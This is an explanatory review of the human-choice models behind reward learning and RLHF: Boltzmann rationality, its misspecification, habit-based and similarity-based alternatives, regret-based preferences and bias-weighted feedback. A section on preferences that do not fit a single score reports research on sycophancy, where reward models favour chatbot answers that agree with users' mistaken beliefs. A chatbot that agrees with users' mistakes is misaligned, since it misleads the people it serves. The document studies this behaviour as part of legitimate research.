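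They tested the relationship with simulated biases and with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players, then shifted the learner's model of the player step by step from near-perfect play towards this imitation. The error in the inferred position shrank as the model improved, and there was no sign that a small modelling error caused a large reward error. This is useful evidence from real behaviour, although the reward had only one unknown number.

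Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which modelling errors still let a learner get the right answer from unlimited data. The answer depends on what the learner needs:

- **The best policy.** The Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of mistakes as long as the best action is always the most likely one. The person who spends 80% of the time fails this test.
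- **The correct ranking of all policies.** The Boltzmann model tolerates a wrong β, but no other error in the model of the person.

The second requirement is much stricter, but Skalse and Abate point out that it may be the relevant one in complex environments, where finding the best policy is usually impractical. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating β does harm, which is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result about β. With unlimited data, a wrong β changes only the scale of the learned reward, but with a handful of choices it also makes the learner overconfident.

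Under the Boltzmann model, even small errors about how people discount the future or how the environment works can make the learned reward seriously wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when their rankings are opposite. If the learner's discount factor is even slightly wrong, there is no guarantee that the distance between the learned and true rewards will be below 0.5 for every possible true reward. The same holds if the learner is wrong about the probabilities of each action's outcomes.

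For example, suppose a reward function gives 990 points for entering a room and takes away 1,000 points one step later. For a person with a discount factor of 0.99, the two amounts cancel and don't affect behaviour, so a learner that assumes 0.99 can't determine whether the person's reward function contains them. If the person's discount factor is really 0.98, the later loss counts as only 980, which leaves a gain of 10. Multiplying both amounts by 100 raises the gain to 1,000, so a tiny error in the discount factor can create a gain that outweighs everything else the person wants.

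Errors about the environment work the same way. A reward of 1,000 for heads and −1,000 for tails has an expected value of 0 if the coin is fair, but 20 if heads comes up 51% of the time.

Hong and colleagues, by contrast, proved that a small error in the discount factor causes at most a proportionally small error in predicted behaviour, and hence in the reward if their condition holds. The two results are compatible because Hong and colleagues assume that the data identify a single reward function, which rules out hidden amounts that cancel. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real problems. They add that the distance Hong and colleagues use can be tiny even when two reward functions rank policies in opposite ways. The bound can also be too loose to be useful. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound on D is 400.

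However, Skalse and Abate describe the worst case over all possible reward functions, and few people want anything like a payment of 990 points followed by a loss of 1,000. A learner could exclude such reward functions from the start, as long as it kept the true one. The more optimistic result is probably the better guide when a reward has a few meaningful unknowns, such as the position of a landing pad. It is less reassuring when the reward is a neural network that can assign almost any score to anything.

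### When preferences don't fit a single score

A further problem in chatbot training is that raters' preferences between answers may not fit any set of Bradley–Terry scores. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) construct an example involving sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken beliefs. Answers A and B agree with the user, while C and D correct the mistake. The chatbot produces A 10% of the time, B 50%, C 30% and D 10%, and these frequencies determine how much each pair of answers counts.

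| Pair | Raters who prefer the agreeing answer | Log-odds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or C | 41.4% | −0.35 | 12.5% |
| A or D | 12.6% | −1.94 | 4.2% |
| B or C | 35.6% | −0.59 | 62.5% |
| B or D | 98.0% | +3.89 | 20.8% |

Log-odds are the natural unit here because, under Bradley–Terry, they equal the gap in reward between two answers. Their weighted average is +0.316, which favours the agreeing answers. But the Bradley–Terry rewards that Shapira and colleagues fitted to all the preferences were on average 0.066 lower for the agreeing answers than for the correcting ones.

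Raters prefer B to D 98% of the time, D to C 94% of the time, and C to B 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences, because they form a cycle. The fitted rewards are a compromise that puts B only about 0.3 above D, which corresponds to B winning 58% of the time. This removes most of the advantage over D that had pushed B's average log-odds above zero.

Whether the fitted reward contradicts the raters depends on how one adds up their preferences. The agreeing answers win only about 48% of the weighted comparisons, so a simple count of wins favours the correcting answers, as the fitted reward does. The poor fit works against sycophancy here, but the example shows that a fitted reward can reverse one reasonable summary of the data even with unlimited comparisons.

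Even a perfect fit would not remove the raters' biases. Shapira and colleagues prove that if preferences follow Bradley–Terry, the gap in average reward between the two groups equals the average log-odds. The reward then fully reproduces any tendency among raters to favour agreement, as measured by those log-odds.

They also looked for such a tilt in three public reward models trained on human comparisons. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistaken view and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers received the higher average reward. Choosing the highest-scoring of several new answers made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the others. The measured tilt may partly reflect style, because the researchers used different instructions for the two sets of answers, and the reward models may have scored a more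 encouraging tone higher.

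## Which models of people do better?

The Boltzmann rule combines several assumptions: that each choice is independent of the last, that every option counts separately, that every judgement has the same β and, in most RLHF work, that people compare total rewards. Researchers have tried dropping each one, mostly while keeping the exponential formula.

### Mistakes that repeat

People form habits, and Laidlaw and Dragan (2022) built a model around this in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*. In their example, a commuter has three routes to work, worth 4, 5 and 1, and takes the first route four days in a row. Under Boltzmann rationality, the chance of that run is only about 1 in 200. For the fifth day, the model still gives the second route a probability of 72% and the first 27%, the same as on day one, because it treats each day's choice as independent of the others once the rewards are known.

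The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) applies the exponential rule to whole policies:

p(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total reward that policy π earns on average. The person picks a policy once, with some noise, and then sticks to it. For the commuter, a policy is a set of three probabilities, such as taking the first route nine days in ten and the second route otherwise. An observer begins by favouring policies that earn a lot, then uses Bayes' rule to shift towards those that fit the commuter's behaviour. Past actions now carry information because they all came from the same policy.

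With β = 1 and each policy scored by its average reward per day, the predicted chance of taking the first route is 35% on day one. It rises to 52%, 62% and 68% over the next three days, then reaches 73% on day five, the figure Laidlaw and Dragan report.

Most tasks have too many policies to do this calculation exactly. Laidlaw and Dragan approximate it with a neural network that takes the current situation and a list of random numbers, and returns a probability for each action. Each list of numbers produces a different policy. Training favours both high rewards and variety, since otherwise every list could produce the same good policy. A second network estimates the variety by learning to tell these policies from randomly generated ones. To predict behaviour, Laidlaw and Dragan sampled 50,000 policies, simulated an episode with each, and trained another network to predict the next action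 from the episode so far. The method requires a simulator of the task but no human data.

The test data were recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Boltzmann rationality predicted the players' actions no better than chance in all three kitchen layouts. The Boltzmann policy distribution (BPD) did nearly as well as a model trained to imitate other human players, although its only human data came from the game in progress, which lasted about three minutes. When a player kept making the same poor move in the same situation, the BPD began to predict that move, while Boltzmann rationality kept predicting a better one.

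The gap is partly due to the players' inactivity. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* notes in an appendix that the players did nothing in most recorded steps, so a model can score well by predicting that they will do nothing. With these steps removed, Boltzmann rationality predicted better than before, but still worse than the BPD and the imitation model.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained software partners to cooperate with each model of a person. Partners trained with the BPD consistently scored higher than those trained with Boltzmann rationality, but they were tested with a program that imitated human players, not with real people. Partners that could remember the player's earlier moves did about as well as those that couldn't, so there is little evidence that adapting to an individual helped.

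In all the Overcooked tests, the researchers knew the reward function, because the game defines what counts as success. They expect the BPD to improve reward learning too, but left this for future work. They argue that a model that can't explain behaviour when the reward is known can't be relied on to infer an unknown one. This is reasonable, but Shah and colleagues' experiment with learned planners showed that good prediction isn't enough on its own to infer rewards. The BPD at least links behaviour to reward, by assuming that people are usually close to optimal.

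Suppose a learner sees the commuter take the first route every day, and knows that the first two routes are worth 4 and 5 but not which is which. Under Boltzmann rationality with β = 1, each day multiplies the odds that the first route is better by about 2.7, so they reach 55 to 1 after four days. Under the BPD, the whole habit counts as one noisy choice, so the odds are less than 2 to 1 after four days and never exceed 2.7 to 1. A learner using the BPD is therefore much less likely to mistake a habit for a preference, but it also learns very little from a commuter who takes the first route every day because they like it best.

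### Options that resemble one another

A separate flaw comes from Luce's axiom that the odds between two options don't depend on which others are available. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) give the example of two equally good paths to a goal, one on the left and one on the right. Boltzmann rationality gives each a probability of 50%. If two more paths are added on the right, almost identical to the first, each of the four gets 25%. The predicted chance of going left halves, even though the person has no new reason to go right.

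This matters for robots because a continuous movement has endless slight variations. Language has slight variations too, such as "cat" and "feline" in an example from *RLHF and IIA* (2023). Adding "feline" to a choice between "dog" and "cat" shouldn't make anyone less likely to choose "dog", but the models behind RLHF imply that it does.

Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS, divides each path's weight by the number of paths like it:

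P(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ,ξ′).

Here R(ξ) is the reward of path ξ, and s(ξ,ξ′) measures how similar ξ is to path ξ′. The sum includes ξ itself, so if the three paths on the right are practically identical, each one's weight is divided by three, and the chance of going left stays at 50%.

To test this, they recruited 80 people online and excluded three who failed an attention check. One group chose among paths around an obstacle in a grid, with one good path on each side, and 47.5% went left. A second group of 37 people saw two extra paths on the right, and 41% went left. Based on the first group's choices, Boltzmann rationality predicts that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicts 47.5%. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS one. This is good evidence against the Boltzmann prediction, though 37 people are too few to show that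 duplicates have no effect. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three paths on the right.

Duplicates also distort what a learner infers. If a person demonstrates a path with many close alternatives, a Boltzmann learner treats the demonstration as weak evidence, because the person had many other options that were about as good. It treats an unusual path as strong evidence. In simulations, LESS and the Boltzmann model each inferred rewards more accurately than the other when the simulated people followed that model.

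Bobu and colleagues then asked 12 people to guide a robot arm carrying a mug. In one task, they had to keep the mug away from a laptop. The learner compared each demonstration with a random sample of other paths. In the laptop task, with samples of up to 100 paths, inferences from one person's demonstration varied less with the choice of sample under LESS than under the Boltzmann model. When the learner pooled all 12 demonstrations, however, LESS was less consistent than the Boltzmann model. Nobody knew the participants' exact preferences, so the test measured consistency, not accuracy.

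Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that near-copies of an answer can also change the rewards that RLHF learns from raters who disagree. When every pair of answers counts equally, the standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 55% of the time, and B to C 70% of the time. A has the highest average win rate, 57.5% to B's 55%. If someone adds a reworded copy of C, A's average falls to 56.7% and B's rises to 60%. B now ranks first, although most raters still prefer A to B. Their remedy, like LESS, gives less weight to answers that have many near-copies. In a small experiment with one prompt and language models as raters, it made the learned rewards much less sensitive to copies.

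### A different β for each judgement

None of this helps with the question about Linda, and neither does lowering β for everyone. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) instead lets β vary with the situation, so a learner can expect more mistakes in some situations than in others. Horter and colleagues (2026) go further and set β separately for each judgement.

They ask a language model to estimate the probability, D, that a person's chosen answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set

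β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))),

where θ is the threshold at which a judgement starts to lose most of its weight, and k controls how sharply this happens. In their main experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.4. If D is 0.2, β is 0.998, and if D is 0.6, β is 0.002. In practice, the method comes close to deleting the judgements that the language model flags.

This can reverse the learned ranking. Suppose three of four annotators give the wrong answer about Linda. If the judge flags those three choices, the fourth annotator's answer determines the ranking. The method therefore needs at least some people to resist the bias, because deleting mistakes doesn't reveal the right answer.

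The model also has to rate the answer the person chose, not just how tempting the question is. If it discounts every answer to a tempting question, it treats the fourth annotator like the other three. In a small test with 21 questions, a version that rated the chosen answer reached 54.6% accuracy, while one that rated only the question reached 9.4%, about the same as a fixed β.

The main experiment used CogBias, a collection of about 29,000 test questions covering 29 biases. Horter and colleagues reduced each question to two options, the least biased answer and the most biased one. They simulated human labels that favoured the biased answer three times out of four, trained a reward model on these labels, and used it to train a language model. On held-out questions, the resulting model chose the unbiased answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the untrained model and about 1.7% for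 models trained with a fixed β. The fixed-β models therefore chose the biased answer almost every time, although the labels favoured it only 75% of the time. When the simulated labels favoured the biased answer by 5 to 1, the method's accuracy fell to 53.5%.

These large gains depended heavily on how well the judge recognised each bias. Compared with a fixed β, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find cases where the judge's scores pointed the wrong way, and reversed them. They chose k and θ by checking which values best separated correct answers from biased ones.

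Real annotators may be harder to correct than simulated ones, especially on questions without a right answer. Probability theory gives a right answer to the question about Linda, but it can't be used to tell whether a reader who prefers a reassuring reply is biased or simply likes reassurance. The judge has to classify the preference one way or the other, so its criterion for bias becomes the normative assumption. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's stated preferences risks paternalism. They defend their method by saying that they correct only errors that psychologists have long studied.

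### What people compare

Even a perfect β won't help if the formula uses the wrong quantity to compare clips of behaviour. RLHF usually models people as preferring the clip with the higher total reward. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes two clips of a speeding car. In the first, the car is heading for a brick wall when the clip ends. In the second, the car avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher total because it ends before the crash, while the second includes the penalty for the scrape. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

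Their model compares the regret of the clips, which here means the value that the driver's decisions lost compared with the best available ones:

regret = Σ_t [V*(s_t) − Q*(s_t,a_t)].

V* is the value of the best available action, and Q* is the value of the action the driver took. The model puts regret into the usual exponential formula, so it predicts that people will tend to prefer the clip with less regret. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a follow-up, gives an example of two clips that each have a total reward of −2. One contains only the best moves and has no regret, while the other has a regret of 4. With β = 1, a model based on total reward predicts an even split, but the regret model predicts that 98% of people will choose the first clip.

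Preferences based on total reward can also fail to identify the task. Suppose a delivery van loses 1 point at every step until it reaches its destination, so it should hurry. If it gained 1 point at every step instead, it should avoid arriving. The difference in total reward between two clips of equal length is the same in both cases, so a learner can't distinguish the two tasks from preferences based on total reward, though it can from preferences based on regret.

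Knox and colleagues taught 50 people the rewards in a delivery game and collected 1,812 of their preferences between clips. The regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57% to the choices people made, a modest improvement on 54% for the total reward model and 50% for guessing. With enough data, both models learned rewards that led to near-optimal driving, but the regret model more often did so with less data. The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is doubtful when they know little about the task. It also makes little difference to most chatbot training, where raters compare single replies rather than long sequences of decisions.

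Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the opposite approach and changed how people answer so that they fit the model. They used the same delivery game and three kinds of influence:

- **Showing the numbers.** About 40 people in each group saw the total reward or the regret of each clip. Their choices moved clearly towards whichever they saw. This isn't practical for real reward learning, because calculating either number requires the true reward function.
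- **Training.** Ten people in each group learned to calculate one of the two quantities. Both groups' choices moved towards the model they had learned. When people had to apply the training to a new game, only the total-reward group's choices still moved significantly, perhaps because regret was too tiring to work out.
- **Rewording the question.** Nine people in each group answered a new question in place of "Which path do you prefer?" Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly but significantly towards total reward. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect.

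Choices that fit the model better didn't always lead to better learned rewards. In the original game, the learner did worse with choices from people trained on total reward than with choices from an untrained group. Rewording the question is the easiest method and looks worth trying, but the groups were very small. The experiments also addressed only which quantity people compare, not whether training or a better question would stop them from making mistakes like the one about Linda.

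### What each approach must know beforehand

Each approach needs information or assumptions that the observed choices don't supply:

| Approach | What it must know beforehand |
|---|---|
| BPD | How the task works, and either the person's reward function or a set of candidates. It also assumes that the person is usually close to optimal. |
| LESS | Which other options the person had, and which features make two options similar. |
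| β set for each judgement | What counts as a bias, and how to recognise it in an answer. |
| Regret model | How actions change the situation, so that it can work out the best decisions under each candidate reward function. |
| Influencing people | Which model people should follow, and how to teach or prompt them to follow it. Showing them the numbers also requires the true reward function. |
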